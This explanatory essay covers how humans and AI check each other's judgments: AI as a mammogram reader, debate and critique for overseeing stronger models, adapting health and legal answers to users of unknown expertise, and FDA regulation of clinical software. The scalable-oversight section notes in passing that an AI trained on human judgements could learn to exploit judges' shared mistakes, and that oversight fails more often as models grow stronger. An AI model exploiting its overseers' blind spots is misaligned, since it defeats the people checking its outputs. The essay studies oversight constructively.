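The best way to combine two reviewers' judgments depends on whether misses or false alarms do more harm. In cancer screening, a miss is usually worse than a false alarm, so either reviewer should be able to raise a concern. When both mistakes do similar harm, requiring the reviewers to agree leaves fewer errors overall. A second reviewer who makes exactly the same mistakes as the first adds nothing. Similarly, extra opinions added little among medical students who misread the same lung scans.

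An AI can also be the reviewer with different blind spots, as long as people don't see its answer before giving their own. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial called ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. If the AI flagged a scan that they had passed, the scan went to a meeting for discussion. Two radiologists plus the AI did better than conventional reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives results from the same trial with fewer readers. One radiologist plus the AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists (4% more, with a confidence interval of 0 to 9%), and the AI alone found 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more).

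### When the AI knows more than the overseer

Radiologists can read a mammogram without AI, but an overseer who has to check unfamiliar science or a long proof may have no useful opinion without help. Researchers call the problem of supervising AI on such tasks scalable oversight. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. They hoped each side would expose flaws in the other's argument that the judge would have missed. In a simpler method, critique, an AI points out problems in a proposed answer.

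*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that early experiments on debate gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help judges answer questions about a text that they could not read in full. Studies in 2023 and 2024 had better results, but their debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. When another 2024 study removed that advantage, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question on their own. The successes therefore showed that debate can give judges information they lack, which is easier than helping them follow reasoning that is too difficult for them.

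Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of opposing claims about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose the claim they believed and rated their confidence. They then read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. The debaters had no hidden text. In a comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one claim, which was false half the time.

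| Help given | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, followed by a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, with several people's answers combined in a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate raised accuracy and also affected confidence. People who were very confident after a debate were more likely to be right, and those who had been less confident at the start gained more. The single adviser did not improve accuracy. This is a reason for caution about ordinary chatbots, which also usually present one side.

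The size of the benefit is less certain. People in the debate condition started ten points lower than those with the single adviser, so they had more mistakes to correct, and they finished only nine points ahead. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related claims, but the eight-point rise on those claims was not statistically significant.

Even after a debate, people were wrong 42% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If they caught 57.6% of an AI's errors and accepted 57.6% of its right answers, they would improve its accuracy only if it were wrong more than 42% of the time. Non-experts with this kind of help should therefore not have the final say over an AI that is right 90% of the time, but they could decide which answers to send to an expert. Developers could also train a model on many such judgements, because random mistakes tend to average out. Shared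 mistakes would remain, and an AI could learn to exploit them.

People did better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where they judged COVID-19 claims correctly 70.1% of the time with debate. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. However, Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit of debate for AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. Both models were far more accurate than the human participants from the start, so debate may be least dependable for the judges an organisation would otherwise prefer.

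When Carro and colleagues had similar AI judges discuss their answers, judges in the minority abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. In more varied groups, the reverse happened. Having copies of one model check each other could therefore remove right answers, which is another reason to choose reviewers who are likely to miss different errors.

There is less evidence on critique. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judges are weak AI models that see a proposed answer and a critic's argument about it, so the results may not apply to people. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies with human judges and concludes that it is difficult to give useful help to someone who already has the output of an AI known to be right most of the time.

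*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 study that compared methods of oversight in four games. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability between overseer and AI, but every method failed more often as the AI became stronger. An organisation that has measured how often its overseers catch bad output from one model should therefore measure again whenever it installs a more capable one.

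## How general-purpose assistants should serve users of unknown expertise

A company that offers a general-purpose assistant to the public usually knows little about its users and cannot choose them, whereas an employer can choose and test the people who check an AI's output. A question about the highest safe dose of a drug might come from a pharmacist, a pharmacy student or a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. The same models answer all of them, often based only on the words of the question.

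### Guessing expertise from wording

An assistant could estimate a user's expertise from how they write. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, looked for signs of expertise in 1,198 ordinary questions to a company's assistant for a customer-data platform. Experts' questions contained nearly twice as many technical terms as those of intermediate users and were slightly longer. A language model that rated the questions from 0 (novice) to 2 (expert) also scored experts' questions higher, but the averages were only 0.53 for experts and 0.43 for intermediate users. An average of 0.53 means that the model rated at most about a quarter of the experts' questions as expert.

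The researchers then asked 16 users of the platform to answer questions from its certification exams with the assistant's help. They had ten minutes for each set of eight. Three experts never consulted the assistant, which left 13 people to analyse, and among them the signs of expertise pointed the wrong way:

| | Novices | Intermediate users | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions sent per person | 17.6 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
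| Length (words) | 20.1 | 9.3 | 10.8 |
| Technical terms per question | 1.97 | 1.60 | 1.22 |
| Expertise as rated by the language model | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

The novices often pasted in the exam question, although the researchers had told them not to, so the technical vocabulary in their prompts came from whoever wrote the exam. The assistant in the study used expertise levels the researchers had set in advance from each person's job and experience. If it had judged by wording instead, it might have taken the novices for experts and given them short answers full of jargon.

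Patients can easily sound like experts if they paste in a scan report or a paragraph from a specialist's letter. A doctor typing on a phone between appointments may write only a few plain words. Wording is probably a better guide to expertise when people describe a problem themselves, but the assistant can't always tell whether they have.

When most users are laypeople, an assistant that guesses users' expertise fairly accurately can still mistake many laypeople for professionals. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are professionals and the assistant classifies 80% of each group correctly. It will recognise 160 professionals and mistake 160 laypeople for professionals, so half the people it treats as professionals will be laypeople.

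### Asking users and checking licences

The assistant could ask users about their expertise. Many would answer honestly, but if the company gave full answers only to doctors, some patients would say they were doctors. They would have much less reason to lie if their reply changed only the style of the explanation. Self-descriptions also share a weakness with the self-rated expertise in the personal-finance experiment, where confidence affected who took advice more than accuracy did.

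A licence check is harder to fool. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a free version of ChatGPT for American physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists. To sign up, they need a licence that an outside company can verify and a National Provider Identifier, the number that identifies American health professionals. The check excludes medical students and registered nurses, who may know far more than a layperson, and, for now, all clinicians abroad.

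A licence is also weak evidence of skill on a particular question. In the German study of wound photographs, qualifications were only a limited guide to accuracy. A licensed psychiatrist may know little more about a rare rash than a well-read patient. Li and colleagues faced a similar problem when they defined expertise by job and experience, since two people with the same job and experience may know different parts of the platform.

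### Three policies

A company could restrict specialist advice to professionals. The best argument for this is that people who can't check an answer have no protection when it is wrong, and laypeople tend to follow fluent explanations whether the answers are right or wrong. In one trial, members of the British public who used chatbots for medical scenarios did no better than people who mostly used Google, so they would have lost little under a restriction. That trial used old models, however, and the argument weakens as answers improve and assistants ask better questions. Professionals also follow much wrong advice, so restriction would only reduce the harm.

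The case for giving everyone full answers is also strong, because many people have nobody else to ask. A tenant facing eviction next week may be unable to afford a lawyer, and a patient may wait months for a specialist. If they would otherwise guess, even fairly unreliable advice can help them. Laypeople also have the most errors to correct, and in the photograph experiment by Caplin and colleagues, most of them would have done better by following the AI every time. But an answer that is complete for a doctor may still mislead a patient, because the patient doesn't know which detail would change it.

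Under the third policy, everyone can get the same facts, but the assistant adapts how it presents them. A layperson might get plain words, questions about symptoms they didn't mention and a clear statement of what would make the problem urgent, while a doctor gets doses and sources. This avoids denying anyone information because the assistant misjudged their expertise. The policy depends on the adapted answers being better for the people who receive them, and there is little evidence on whether they are.

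Li and colleagues tested an assistant that gave novices more detail, simpler language and step-by-step directions, and gave experts shorter, more technical answers. On the questions for which people consulted the assistant, novices scored 56% with adapted answers and 49.2% with ordinary ones. Experts also did better with adapted answers, scoring 74.2% against 68.3%, but intermediate users did worse with them, scoring 51.3% against 56.3%. The five novices together answered at most 40 questions in each condition, so they gained at most about three correct answers.

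Participants found the adapted assistant more helpful but also more mentally demanding, probably because its answers to novices were longer and took more time to arrive. Four novices later compared pairs of answers without a time limit and found the adapted one easier to understand in about 86% of comparisons. The best form of answer therefore depends on the user's available time as well as their knowledge. Li and colleagues recommend letting users adjust the answers, for example with a switch for length. An assistant that gives a short answer and offers more detail doesn't need to guess the right level of detail the first time.

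### A calculation with invented users

Suppose that 80% of an assistant's users are laypeople and 20% are professionals. The professionals behave like the sceptical expert in the first example, so right advice raises their accuracy by 10 points (g) and wrong advice lowers it by 8 (l). Without advice, laypeople are right half the time. They follow 80% of full answers that contradict them, whether right or wrong, so g and l are both 40 points for them. With adapted answers, they follow 70% of right advice that contradicts them and 40% of wrong advice, so g is 35 and l is 20. For simplicity, assume professionals do equally well with either form.

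If the AI is right 60% of the time, laypeople gain an average of 8 points from full answers (0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 40) and 13 points from adapted answers (0.6 × 35 − 0.4 × 20).

These figures assume that laypeople would otherwise decide alone. If they would instead have seen a professional who is right 80% of the time, but skip the visit because the assistant has answered, they lose the 30 points of accuracy the visit would have added over deciding alone. Full answers then leave them 22 points less accurate than they would have been without the assistant. The table gives the average effect across all users, in points, compared with having no assistant.

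| What laypeople would do otherwise | AI accuracy | Professionals only | Full answers for all | Adapted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide alone | 60% | +0.6 | +7.0 | **+11.0** |
| Decide alone | 90% | +1.6 | **+27.2** | +25.2 |
| See a professional | 60% | **+0.6** | −17.0 | −13.0 |
| See a professional | 90% | +1.6 | **+3.2** | +1.2 |

Each policy is best in at least one row. Restriction works best when the AI is weak and people have a better source of advice. When the AI is very accurate, full answers are best, because the caution that protects laypeople from wrong advice also makes them reject some correct advice.

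With the weaker AI, adapted answers are better than restriction only if fewer than about 43% of laypeople would otherwise have seen a professional. The same assistant could therefore be good for a country with few doctors but bad for one where most people can see one within a day.

When the stronger AI advises laypeople who would otherwise decide alone, adapted answers become better than full ones if losing a right answer does more than 2.25 times as much harm as correcting a wrong one does good. That seems likely for questions about chest pain and unlikely for questions about which form to file.

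Misjudging expertise does more harm under some policies than others. Suppose the assistant misclassifies a fifth of each group. In the first row, some laypeople get full answers by mistake, and the benefit of the adapted policy falls from 11 points to about 10. In the third row, a fifth of laypeople are mistakenly left unrestricted and skip their visit to a professional, while a fifth of professionals lose access. The effect of the restriction then changes from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of about 3. A company that can only guess at expertise should therefore use the guess to adjust its explanations, not to decide who gets an answer.

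The largest losses in the table come from people skipping a doctor's visit they would otherwise have made. An assistant could avoid most of those losses by answering the question and still persuading those who need a doctor to see one.

### What the companies do

As written, OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibit "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. According to FindLaw, the 29 October 2025 update also required human review when people use ChatGPT for high-stakes decisions in certain fields, including law.

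In practice, the policy is closer to giving everyone full answers. The law firm Baker Donelson points out in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that people can still ask ChatGPT for legal, medical and financial advice, and that the revisions are mainly meant to limit the company's liability. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, Google and Anthropic use disclaimers about legal advice for the same purpose, which shifts responsibility to the user.

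Nothing in the trials suggests that moving responsibility to laypeople makes them better at spotting errors. A general warning that answers may be wrong appears on every answer, so it might make people follow less of both the right and the wrong advice. For users who follow both equally often, that reduces the benefit whenever the AI is more accurate than they are. Warning only about doubtful answers could be more useful, if the model can identify them.

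OpenAI has also built separate products, including ChatGPT Health for consumers, which it introduced to a small group of early users in January 2026. It began offering the service to users across the United States in July (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026) and extended it to more platforms, including Mac and Android, in November (Ubergizmo, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms*, 2026). Users can connect their medical records and data from health apps. In its January announcement, OpenAI described the product as support for medical care, not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

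Giving the assistant access to medical records could partly solve the problem of patients leaving out important facts. If the record lists a blood thinner, the assistant can take it into account even if the patient forgets to mention it. But the record can't show that today's headache came on suddenly, so the assistant still has to ask.

The clinicians' version of ChatGPT adds cited searches of medical literature, help with documents, and continuing-education credits. OpenAI tells clinicians that they remain responsible for all care decisions and should verify information as appropriate. A patient can put the same medical question to ordinary ChatGPT, so the licence check restricts access to extra tools more than to medical knowledge. In the study by Kim and colleagues, sources helped people reject a language model's wrong answers, which is a reason to make sources as prominent for patients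 as for clinicians.

OpenAI's published evidence for both products mostly concerns the quality of their answers. It evaluates the consumer product's model with HealthBench, a test that scores answers against criteria written by physicians. For the clinicians' version, Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* reports that physicians rated 99.6% of a set of responses safe and accurate, and that GPT-5.4 in this version outperformed human physicians on a professional version of the test. These results are impressive, but they don't measure what a patient or doctor decides after reading the answer. In the British trial, the models also identified conditions well on their own, but the people using them did not.

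### How American rules separate clinicians from patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which software for health professionals a 2016 law exempts. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace.
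- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

The FDA counts software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a medical device. For example, a program that suggests a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics would be a device if it made the suggestion directly to the patient. If the program makes the suggestion to a doctor instead and meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on it. The FDA may also choose not to enforce its rules on some low-risk software for patients.

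The evidence supports treating the two groups differently, but not assuming that a licence is enough protection. People who can review the basis for a recommendation may not do so. Wrong suggestions often misled even very experienced mammogram readers, and planted errors lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan, even though they could check ordinary references.

The FDA's guidance excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the version issued earlier in January, objects that the agency cites only one article, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias. The later trials provide much stronger evidence for the concern and suggest that it applies beyond emergencies, since the physicians in Pakistan had more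 than 12 minutes per case.

Cooley explains that software had to offer more than one recommendation under the FDA's 2022 guidance, but that under the 2026 version the agency will often tolerate a single one if only one option is clinically appropriate. A list leaves the doctor a choice, but there is no good evidence that lists protect anyone, and the study by Spitzer and colleagues gives weak evidence that they increase over-reliance among radiologists.

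General-purpose assistants are hard to place in this scheme because the rules depend heavily on what a company intends its software to do. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis, but a user can still describe a rash and ask what it is. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to gather views, without changing any rules. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper does not settle which uses of generative AI count as devices, and that formal policy could be months or years away.

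The main idea of the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices is to judge risk by how strongly the software directs or takes an action and how harmful a wrong output would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, gives examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, but telling someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, even though the software only provides information.

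Three details fit the trial evidence well. The FDA might rate software for patients as riskier because patients cannot check its output. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction would not make it count as less directive. An assistant that sent everyone to the emergency department would score lower for doing so. Otherwise, a company worried about liability could make its product look safe by referring every user with a headache to a hospital.

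Responsibility remains in dispute. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because their makers are best placed to evaluate them. OpenAI's terms for clinicians point the other way. The companies have the data to find out how often their models are wrong, while a doctor can notice only some of the errors on their own patients, so the groups have a good case on testing. A doctor who ignores an obvious mistake is a different matter. By November, patients, providers and companies had sent the FDA hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

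### Modes meant for learning

A student's needs differ from a patient's, because being given the correct answer can keep a student from learning. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have modes for learners, in which the assistant asks questions and gives hints before giving a finished answer. These modes adapt to the user's aim, which the user can state, so the assistant doesn't have to guess the user's expertise.

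In the school trial in Turkey, a tutor similar to a general-purpose assistant's learning mode avoided the plain chatbot's harm to learning, but its users scored no higher on the exam than students without AI. The tutor also had teachers' advice and the correct solutions, which a general-purpose learning mode lacks. Newer models need that help less, at least in school mathematics.

The larger problem is that learning modes are optional. The Turkish researchers decided which students got the tutor, but a student at home can switch to the ordinary assistant and ask for the solution. The students who had the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less, so they would have had little reason to switch to a tutor. If the students who choose a learning mode are mostly those who would have asked for hints anyway, they will do well on later tests even if the mode has no effect.

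Li and colleagues found a possible sign that adapted answers make people think more. With adapted answers, people said they had worked out the exam answer from the assistant's response in 34.6% of cases, compared with 18.2% with ordinary answers. However, they also guessed more often with adapted answers, and the researchers did not test what they remembered afterwards.

A company could find out whether a learning mode works by turning it on by default for a random half of the students who agree to take part, letting them switch it off, and testing everyone without AI a month later. Comparing the two halves, including students who switched the mode off, would show the effect of offering it. A third group without any AI would show whether students had learned more than they would have from their usual materials.

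### What a provider could measure

Testing the model alone before release is cheap and necessary for a company. The FDA's discussion paper proposes ten kinds of benchmark. According to Innolitics, these include whether the model asks follow-up questions, admits uncertainty, and performs equally well for people with different dialects or levels of literacy. A company could also test whether the model performs equally well for people with different knowledge of the subject, using questions that doctors, students and patients have written about the same case.

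Such tests can't show what people do with the answers, so the FDA is considering five further methods. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that benchmarks may miss problems in how people interact with a device. Most of the five methods share this limitation. Running the software on old cases involves no live user, and "shadow deployment" hides its output from the people providing care. Trained actors can play patients, but an actor who has studied a script may mention the sudden headache that a real patient would leave out, much as simulated users do. A prospective study, in which real users act on the answers, is the surest way to measure over-reliance and under-reliance.

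That study should give laypeople, students and professionals the same cases, and include a comparison group who use whatever they normally would. Each person should answer before seeing the advice, and some of the advice should be wrong. The study should measure knowledge of the subject with separate questions, so that luck on the main cases can't make weak users appear to gain.

A company could test with a study of manageable size whether laypeople abandon right answers for wrong AI advice more often than professionals do. If the true rates were 30% for laypeople and 20% for professionals, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 290 responses in each group where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. If everyone sees two wrong AI answers, and laypeople start out right half the time and professionals 80% of the time, the study needs roughly 290 laypeople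 and 180 professionals. It would need somewhat more in practice, because one person's two responses tend to be alike. The researchers should use written cases and correct the planted errors afterwards, so that nobody acts on them.

The FDA's paper suggests monitoring after release by repeating the benchmarks, watching for declining performance, and having clinicians review samples of real conversations. The agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for this monitoring. Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly favours the exchange because studies before release test one version on one group of people. The exchange would also save its clients money. Lenz notes that the FDA has raised the idea before for other devices but has been reluctant to act on it.

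Monitoring often misses rare harms in a very large service. If one in 10,000 of the people who ask ChatGPT about health each week received a dangerous answer, that would be 23,000 people a week. Yet a clinician who read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. Reviewers would do better to sample more heavily from high-risk subjects such as chest pain or drug doses, but they would still miss cases in which the user misunderstood a correct answer.

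To catch those, the company has to ask users what happened next. It could contact a random sample a few days later and ask what they did, whether they saw a professional, and what they would have done without the assistant. People's guesses about the last question are unreliable, so a stronger method is to randomly assign consenting users different forms of answer and compare what they do. The company should report results separately for laypeople and professionals, because in the abstention experiment the changes in two groups cancelled out in the average.

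Skill takes longer to measure. A company could invite some regular users to do a short task without the assistant when they start and again after six months, and give the same task to similar people who had agreed to wait for access. A medical student might diagnose a written case, and a layperson might decide which of several symptoms need urgent care. Waiting lists are practical only for new products or features, because few people who already depend on an assistant will agree to give it up for six months.
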